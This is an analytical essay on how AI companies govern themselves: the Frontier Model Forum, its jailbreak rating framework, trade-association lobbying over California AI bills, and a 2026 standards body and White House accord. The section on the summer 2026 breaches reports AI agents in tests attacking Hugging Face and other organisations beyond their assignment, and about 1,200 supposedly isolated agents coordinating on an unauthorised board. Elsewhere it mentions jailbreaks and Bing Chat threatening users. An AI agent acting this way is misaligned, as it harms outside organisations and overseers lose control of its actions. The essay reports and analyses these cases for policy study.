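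According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum has managed the fund itself since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Later that year the Forum gave more than $5 million to 11 projects. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the projects were chosen from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", but does not name the reviewers. Meridian may have done some of the reviewing, since the calls for proposals went out in late 2024. Even so, there is no longer an independent administrator between the companies and the researchers they fund.

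The grants look quite unlike the tobacco council's. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used its grant to build a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. The test can show that a member's own product is dangerous, and companies, regulators and academics can all use it. Later grants went to Apollo Research, to build monitors for AI agents that scheme, and to the University of Illinois, to test the cyberattack risks of agents that can operate a computer. Companies that wanted to keep these questions unresolved would be unlikely to pay for such work. The remaining doubt is whether the fund's rejections follow a pattern, because outsiders cannot check the 90 or more proposals it turned down in the second round.

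### The agreement to share information

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers in their models. The members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

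- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and the people behind them;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members have a reason to take part because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in the others' models, so a single warning can protect the users of all six companies.

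The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information", including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It also reported that the Forum had used this material to develop guidance on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. But the update gives no example of a flaw that a member repaired, and it gives no dates or number of warnings, so readers cannot tell how often members used the channel.

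In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear", and the February update did little to clarify them.

In May 2026 the Forum published more detail about the rules in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and writing internal policies. The list does not include warning the public or a government about another member's model. The agreement may contain exceptions, for instance where the law requires disclosure. If it does not, a member that learns of a danger through the exchange may have to keep it secret, as the American companies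 did under the vinyl chloride agreement.

The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was in 1973, because attackers can use a published jailbreak immediately. This justifies withholding the method, but not the number of warnings, the type of danger or how long members took to respond. The Forum could publish that information every year without helping anyone attack a model.

Outsiders also have little access to the exchange. The Forum's founding mandate was to share information among companies, governments and other interested parties, but in May 2026 only its members took part. It planned to include other AI companies and was still exploring what to share with governments. Independent researchers find many of the flaws in question, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these researchers have no safe and reliable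 way to inform the companies. Both authors have a stake in this because they work for organisations that do or support AI safety research.

### Advice to governments

Part of the May brief concerns incident reports that governments might require. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event. It treats incident response, the work of containing the damage, as a separate task. It presented the same distinctions two days later at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency.

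The Forum wants governments to define a reportable incident narrowly, with input from the companies that would have to report. It thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and early warning signs. It also advises governments to avoid rules that make sharing information trigger a duty to report, and to set deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis.

These are reasonable points. An authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one, and companies will share less if each admission can lead to a penalty. However, following the advice on near misses could hide a large increase in danger. Suppose AI companies have three harmful incidents in each of two years, but the number of near misses, in which only luck prevented harm, rises from 60 to 120. If the law requires reports only of actual harm, the official record will be the same in both years.

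A government could address the Forum's concern by requiring companies to report serious near misses and keeping the reports confidential. Nuclear regulators can read the industry's own inspection reports on similar terms. The government could also ask for a brief notice within days and a full analysis later, so that companies would not have to guess at causes.

On 4 June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the hacking skills of the latest models were impressive but in line with a long trend (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He called the threat real and described attacks by groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, as well as by criminals with little skill. His testimony goes well beyond the kind of statement that every company could comfortably sign.

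Meserole's evidence for the trend was less convincing than his evidence for the threat. In early 2025 researchers had predicted that scores on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at the beginning of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93. The forecast was fairly good, but danger need not rise as steadily as scores. If a model must complete ten steps to carry out an attack, and has an independent 80 per cent chance at each, it completes about 11 per cent of attacks. At 93 per cent it completes about 48 per cent. Meserole said he was not trying to diminish the new capabilities, only to explain that they should not have surprised anyone.

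Some of what he recommended would also help the Forum's members commercially. He asked for action against adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers in breach of the provider's terms. The safety concern is real, because copied models may lack the original's safeguards. But copying also lets competitors obtain cheaply what members spent heavily to develop. Meserole claimed that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" unless governments also dealt with distillation. This is too strong, because a water company that repairs its old software becomes safer regardless of who built the attacker's model.

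Meserole promised not to advocate specific policy measures, in keeping with the Forum's rule against lobbying. He nevertheless advised Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's own, rather than create new ones.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Forum released the first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum wants companies to measure the severity of these jailbreaks in the same way and to see which ones need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the scale to CVSS, a system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

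Each jailbreak receives four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do nothing that existing models and tools do not already allow | The attacker gets roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
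| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must steer it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the task then runs automatically |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two scores measure likelihood. The four scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how far the other scores can move the rating in either direction, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new cannot be rated high, even if it is easy to find and use.

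The scale compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's score can change even if the jailbreak does not. Suppose a company discovers a weakness in its model in January, when no other tool is as good at the task the weakness makes possible. A year later the company still hasn't fixed the weakness, but someone has released a free model that does the task equally well.

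| | January | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |

The lower score makes sense for triage, or deciding which flaws to repair first. Suppose attackers used the weakness for 40 attacks in the first year. In the second year, they use it for another 40 and use the free model for 60 more. If the company repairs the weakness now, the attackers who rely on it can all switch to the free model, so the repair prevents nothing. The weakness's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already possible, is zero. A security team with a long list of flaws should start with another one.

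Yet attacks have risen from 40 to 100 a year while the score has fallen from 2 to 0. Anyone who took the score for a measure of danger would think the situation had improved. The Forum clearly warns that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and stresses that companies should still deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. But a company under criticism could easily quote the score without the warning.

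The zero is also accurate only if all 40 attackers would switch to another tool. If ten of them know no other tool and would give up, the repair prevents ten attacks a year. A company that rates its own flaws has some incentive to assume that everyone would switch.

A scale that rates each flaw separately could also hide weaknesses that companies share. Suppose three companies' models can all do the same harmful task once jailbroken. If the baseline includes the other companies' jailbroken models, each company can rate its own flaw zero, because attackers already have two alternatives. None of the three has much reason to act, since a repair by one would stop nobody, although repairs by all three would leave attackers without an alternative. Problems of this kind are among the best reasons to have a joint industry body. The Forum could avoid hiding them by leaving members' jailbroken models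 out of the baseline.

In July 2026, before the Forum proposed its scale, Anthropic published an early draft of its own, which it had worked on with partner companies. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

Anthropic released its draft as it restored access to Claude Fable 5, which had been unavailable for three weeks. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the US government had responded by restricting its export. Less capable models could find the same security holes, so the jailbreak would probably have scored close to zero for capability gain. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to want such a scale. It may also have been right that the jailbreak was minor. Techzine agreed, though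 it admitted knowing little about the details.

### The breaches of summer 2026

In his June testimony, Meserole spoke mainly about criminals and hostile states using AI to attack others. Five weeks later, while OpenAI, a Forum member, was testing the hacking skills of its own AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and described the incident in a technical report in August.

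METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic had made its own disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

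The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, later published results on similar behaviour in a simulation. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

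The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its output, contained no entry on the breaches as of 10 September. The latest entry was a 31 July brief on AI agents and biological tools. The Forum may have commented elsewhere or warned its members in private. The list includes 24 briefs, technical reports and research updates on subjects such as thresholds, testing methods and security practices. None of their titles includes the name of a company or model.

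On this evidence, the public learned far more about the breaches from individual companies and outside investigators than from the Forum. One might hope for the reverse, since a joint statement can spare any one company the disadvantage of speaking first, though OpenAI had little choice about speaking once Hugging Face had reported the attack. The Forum also has a fair reason to leave the details to others, because the company concerned knows the facts and five competitors cannot vouch for them.

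After July, readers wanted to know whether the Forum's other members had searched their own records for similar breaches, how far back they had looked and what they had found. The Forum could have collected six answers and published them together, including any refusals, which only a joint body could easily have done. Without such a statement, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had no breaches or had not looked for them.

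### A body with outside members

The Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, admits civil-society groups and universities as well as companies. In 2023, the Forum's founders praised the Partnership's "vital contributions" and promised to work with it, but they did not open the Forum's own membership to civil-society groups and universities.

Outside members may have little influence. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in a public letter that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or persuade them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought civil society's role there was shrinking. If Access Now was right, the companies got credit for listening to their critics without having to do much in response.

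The resignation was still informative, because Access Now had seen the Partnership from the inside and had no product to protect when it explained why it was leaving. The Forum's members all sell or develop AI, so a member that resigned would have commercial reasons to be discreet.

### The five questions

1. Who pays? The members do. The 2024 criteria required each to support the Forum for at least three years, which makes it harder for a company to withdraw its money after a report it dislikes. Philanthropic donors helped to pay for the AI Safety Fund.

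2. Who chooses what is studied? The companies' representatives oversee the programme. Outside specialists contribute to it, for example through working groups on biological risks that met every two months, but they do not govern it.

3. Who can block publication? The Forum has not explained in its annual report how its board votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether one member can veto a text. All material on cyber risks goes through expert review before publication, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, because it might help attackers. The AI Safety Fund promised in 2024 to make the results of its grants public.

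4. Who can see the raw data? Members can see what other members choose to share. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that companies should keep private. The companies would still hold the results, and outsiders would depend on them to sort honestly.

5. What happens to a member that fails or breaks ranks? The published criteria set conditions for joining but no penalty for a member that later falls short of them. A member that revealed what it had learned through the exchange would probably breach the agreement and might receive less information afterwards. The US government acted as an outside backstop when it restricted Fable 5, but it did so case by case and was not enforcing any standard of the Forum's.

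## Trade associations and the evidence dispute over AI laws

The Frontier Model Forum does not lobby, but many of the technology industry's other joint bodies do. They write to legislators about the strength of the evidence as well as the cost of a law. In California, they did so over two bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models. According to Lawfare, the first, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

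### Four claims against SB 1047

Some associations called the harm from AI speculative. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), a letter from a technology trade group, complains that the bill would make developers "engage in speculative fiction". After the legislature passed the bill, the group's Todd O'Boyle accused lawmakers of acting on "science fiction fantasies" (*SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*). A coalition letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) described chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as speculative. It also objected that automated phishing, which is not speculative, could fall under the bill's broad definition of critical harm.

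A second claim was that other laws already covered the problem, or soon would. Chamber of Progress wanted rules for people who misuse AI, not for developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. That argument became weaker within five months of the letter, when Donald Trump revoked an executive order by President Biden that had been a central federal measure.

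Punishing misuse can also leave a faulty design in place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program compromised 5 to 10 per cent of machines on the internet within a day in 1988. A court convicted him under an existing computer crime law, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained.

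Almost every letter warned of economic damage. NVCA (2024), the venture capitalists' association, warned of harm to California's economy and America's lead in AI. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* describes the requirements as "technically infeasible" and likely to hold back safety work too. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which eight organisations signed, objects that some of the mandates went further than the European Union's AI Act. The coalition letter on CCIA's website argued that cloud providers would have to collect personal data from prospective customers, who might then buy from foreign providers. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could check these forecasts against its actual effects.

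The remaining claim was that more research should come before legislation. The U.S. Chamber called the bill "premature". CalChamber (2024), California's largest business lobby, publicised a statement by researchers who criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting".

The associations also relied on each other's sources. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a letter by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which the committee's Democrats had published. Lofgren found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She was questioning the bill's priorities, not arguing that AI needed no new rules. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collected quotations from other opponents, including the AI Alliance. A legislator who counted objections would have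 counted some judgements more than once. Still, legislators and academics, not just industry groups, thought the evidence was weak.

### SB 53 and the developers' own tests

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the California report from a group of academics. By June 2025, they could cite the developers' own test results. OpenAI had written in April that its models were close to able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, quoted the report on these "concerning capability jumps" in a California State Senate press release.

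Test results don't show that harm has occurred, and a developer may benefit if its product seems powerful. But an association could no longer call the risk entirely fictional without contradicting the companies that build the models.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in an analysis that a frontier model might cure disease or "design the next pandemic". In September the committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, a network of technology companies, opposed it unless legislators amended it, though the committee noted that some groups might not have considered the latest changes.

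The bill would produce some of the missing evidence, so it was a good test of the request for more research. An association might have sound reasons to oppose it, such as cost or overlap with other laws, but a lack of evidence could hardly be one. The same test applies to objections to New York's RAISE Act. Bommasani and colleagues describe a New York proposal of the same period under which developers would publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits.

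The committee's list shows that Anthropic, a company the law would bind, found it acceptable, while industry associations did not. The committee did not record memberships, so the list does not show whether Anthropic was going against its own association.

### How a high bar for evidence can favour industry

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a demand for strong evidence favours whoever controls the evidence. Developers decide what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Companies also carry out or fund much AI research. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers because a court may later read the document, so some evidence may never exist.

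Some dangers are also hard to detect in advance. Subtle bias in a model is harder to test for than openly offensive statements. A system can also work well until it fails disastrously, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules immediately. They list 15 process goals, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals and the United States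 one.

Suppose a substantive rule would cost developers $200 million a year and halve the yearly chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. If that chance is 10 per cent without the rule, the rule prevents an expected $1 billion of damage a year. If it is 0.1 per cent, the rule prevents an expected $10 million. A sceptic puts the probability that the higher figure is right at 10 per cent, while a worried official puts it at 50 per cent.

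| Per year | Sceptic | Worried official |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage prevented by the rule | $109 million | $505 million |
| Net gain from imposing the rule now | −$91 million | $305 million |
| Expected net gain if they know the true figure before deciding | $80 million | $400 million |
| Value of knowing the true figure | $80 million | $95 million |

The two disagree about the rule, but each would gain at least $80 million a year from knowing the true figure. A reporting duty that cost $10 million would be worthwhile to both even with a one in seven chance of settling the question. The calculation does not support waiting, because the official who suspends the rule for a year while data come in gives up an expected $305 million. The calculation also assumes that the reports contain useful information before the accident, which may be false if the danger gives no warning.

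Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. One is that it is burdensome. They reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of it voluntarily. The other is that reporting duties will lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. Both replies are fair, but a company that must meet 15 duties in several states at once may still face a heavy burden. Bommasani and colleagues themselves advise states to harmonise their rules for this reason.

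### What the California report takes from tobacco and oil

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco companies' private research to argue for public disclosure. They also draw a lesson about whether states or the federal government should act, because weaker federal regulation overrode states' efforts. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packets, while a proposed South Dakota law would have required a skull and crossbones.

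The California report's energy example involves a trade association. In 1968 a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980, six months after an engineer told its private task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt", the institute published a booklet that played down climate risks. The report's lesson is to "trust but verify", which means using the companies' expertise while independent evaluators check their claims.

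Casper and colleagues also criticise an earlier article by Bommasani and others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies. They found that five of its 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. A later disclaimer mentioned unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, also worked on the California report, which lists only their posts at Stanford. Readers might reasonably want to know about such ties, although authors trying to protect AI companies would be unlikely to ask them to disclose more.

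### The sceptics' reply

Uncertainty about AI risk can be genuine. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts who read the same evidence disagree about whether some of the gravest risks are a few years or decades away. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimating the probability of disaster from AI as capable as humans is meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. The California report counters that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. But physicists had a well-tested theory of the bomb, while the report itself calls the science of testing AI immature.

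Early rules can also be wrong. Many proposals, including SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power or money. Within months of the veto, developers were getting large improvements by letting models compute for longer when answering, and the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability had fallen. A threshold set in 2024 might therefore have missed dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues argue for early action because early choices, such as those that left the internet with weak security, are hard to reverse, but a badly designed law is hard to reverse too.

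The comparison with tobacco also assumes that AI is harmful, which is what it is meant to prove. Casper and colleagues take their examples of delay from tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, all cases in which the danger was real. An industry wrongly accused of causing harm would also ask for evidence. Casper and colleagues also print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a letter by members of Congress on SB 1047 to show how alike the two sound. But similar wording does not show that the speakers had similar motives or were equally mistaken. Bommasani and colleagues expressly decline to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, many of whom have called for transparency.

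This reply is a strong argument against bans and strict liability but a much weaker one against reporting duties, because real uncertainty is a reason to collect information.

### Two coalitions of 2026

By July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia then launched an alliance to defend open models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI*. In November, companies that use AI formed their own council (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

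| | Open Secure AI Alliance | America's AI Deployer Council |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 27 July 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Members | More than 120 by August, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and CrowdStrike | FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines |
| Interest in AI | Many sell chips, cloud services, security software or models | They use AI in their own businesses |
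| View of risk | People can misuse open models, but closed models carry such risks too | Users must manage risks they may not hear about, and a sudden shutdown would create new ones |
| Request to government | No blanket restrictions on open models | More say for companies that use AI |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance by early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Muncaster (2026) had noted gaps in its membership at the launch, in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*.

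Trade associations called the danger speculative in 2024, but NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* concedes that the risks of cyberattacks and disabled safeguards "are real". The alliance's main argument is that restrictions would hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, closed AI tools refused to help with the forensic work, so Hugging Face used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 actions. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open models.

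It does not answer the main objection of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that nobody can recall or update an open model after its release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) treats the attack on Hugging Face as a test of his argument. But the agents that carried it out ran on closed models, so the attack is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone could download equally capable models.

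### Whether rivals correct each other

Axios suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open models. Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. Each has a reason to point out what the other leaves out, so an official will learn more from hearing both than from hearing either alone.

John Bailey, an adviser to the Deployer Council, told Mills that AI companies must report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses that use their models. Developers had little reason to publicise this gap. The alliance has proposed a confidential exchange for reports of incidents and near misses. Notifying businesses and sharing reports through the exchange could both expose developers' failures to more people, but neither would guarantee that the public is told.

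Rivals do not correct each other when their interests coincide. In its 2024 letter on CCIA's website, the coalition objected to SB 1047's shutdown requirement on behalf of companies that sell AI services. Two years later Bailey warned that a "kill switch" could disrupt businesses that had built a model into critical systems. His concern is legitimate, but a legislator who heard sellers and users agree might overlook others whom a shutdown would protect. Bailey also wants users and developers to do better at "surfacing the real benefits" of AI.

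More associations do not necessarily mean more independent opinions, because the same company can belong to several. Axios' *AI Integrators Council launches* (2025) reports the creation of a group for companies that build AI into their products. Three of its eight founding members, Atlassian, Box and Salesforce, later joined Nvidia's alliance.

Individuals sometimes disagree more with an industry's message than rival associations do. Google and OpenAI signed a July letter in support of open-weight models. Within days, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, compared giving people access to Anthropic's Mythos model to handing out "ballistic missiles". CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan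 CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reports that he was recruiting companies to a separate group on infrastructure risks. His bank later joined the Deployer Council, whose public message is far milder than his remark.

### The five questions

1. Who pays? Members fund the trade associations, but the letters do not reveal which members asked for them. Nvidia and others give the alliance software and data, and its launch text mentions no budget. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home* asks who will own and govern the shared tools.

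2. Who chooses what is studied? The associations mostly selected from other people's opinions instead of commissioning research. Under the alliance's proposal, organisations would decide which incidents to report and the alliance would analyse them.

3. Who can block publication? The associations' letters do not disclose whether any member objected to the wording. The alliance published its reporting proposal for open comment, but the incident reports themselves would be confidential.

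4. Who can see the raw data? The developers hold most of the relevant data. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 47 per cent for openness about risks and 31 per cent for openness about what they do to reduce them. SB 53 should improve this somewhat.

5. What happens to a member that fails or breaks ranks? The letters set no safety standard that a member could fail. Dimon's warnings did not keep his bank out of the Deployer Council. Legislators can act as the outside backstop, but they are also the people the associations are trying to persuade.

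## The planned standards authority and the White House accord, 2026

While trade associations argued over laws, some of the largest AI companies worked on ways to police themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and on 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House accord, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Some critics expect the companies to play down the danger of AI to avoid legislation, while others think the companies are exaggerating it to burden their competitors.

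### How the Authority lost its regulator

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the original proposal on X in July. He wanted the United States to create an organisation, modelled on the US brokers' self-regulator FINRA, that would test the most powerful AI models before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* quotes him as saying that the organisation's funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and highly skilled staff.

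Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then held private talks. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together on Hassabis's idea.

The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. 李 writes that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan writes that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. By 24 September, when The Information reported the plan for the Authority,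 the government had no part in overseeing it.

The three companies were probably not simply trying to avoid regulation, since they had asked for a regulator and other companies helped to stop it. It is unclear whether they would have accepted a strict regulator.

The Authority's reported tasks are:

- to support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
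- to specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- to accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the US Commerce Department's small testing centre. Some members doubted that the centre could keep up. The membership rules were also undecided. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models and so need assessment. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

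Possible leaders included Arati Prabhakar, who directed White House science policy under President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. Leaders from both parties would make the Authority harder to dismiss as partisan, but keeping it independent of its members would be more difficult, because few people can judge these models and many of them have worked with the companies. Christiano would have an obvious conflict of interest if he kept his board seat.

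The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December. An aggregator claimed in October that it already had, but this is hard to reconcile with The Information's report, which gave the end of the year as the earliest likely date. 李 also quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and was sceptical of the idea, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another organisation.

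### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

FINRA writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities, and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets.

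Two features of US law give FINRA much of its power. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to it, so a firm cannot escape a rule by resigning. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's members therefore cannot quietly weaken the rules by themselves, and a small firm that thinks larger competitors have treated it unfairly can complain to the SEC.

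| | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | No legal duty to join; terms undecided |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not announced |
| Continuous monitoring | Daily checks on trading | Not among the reported tasks |
| Licensing | People who sell securities | Auditors, but not AI developers or their staff |
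| Source of money | Members' fees | Probably industry |

The only close match is in the last row. Without compulsory membership, a body whose rules set strict penalties could not go far in applying them. Suppose membership is worth $30 million a year to an AI company because cautious customers prefer to buy from members. If the Authority demands changes that cost the company $80 million a year, the company is $50 million a year better off resigning, and it can keep selling the same model. A brokerage firm, by contrast, would lose most or all of its business if it gave up its FINRA membership, so it will accept nearly any penalty short of expulsion.

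Large customers could discourage companies from leaving the authority by buying only from members. Insurers could do the same by requiring membership, as the reactor owners' insurer did with the nuclear industry's inspection body. The reported plan includes neither measure.

### What the six companies signed

President Trump signed the one-page accord of 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, are therefore outside the accord.

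The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is the White House accord itself, though some commentators treat it as a separate agreement. Hindustan Times gives the phrase as the second half of the accord's full title, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* uses it for a text with the same signatories and the same four commitments.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reproduces much of the wording. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

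1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

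The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

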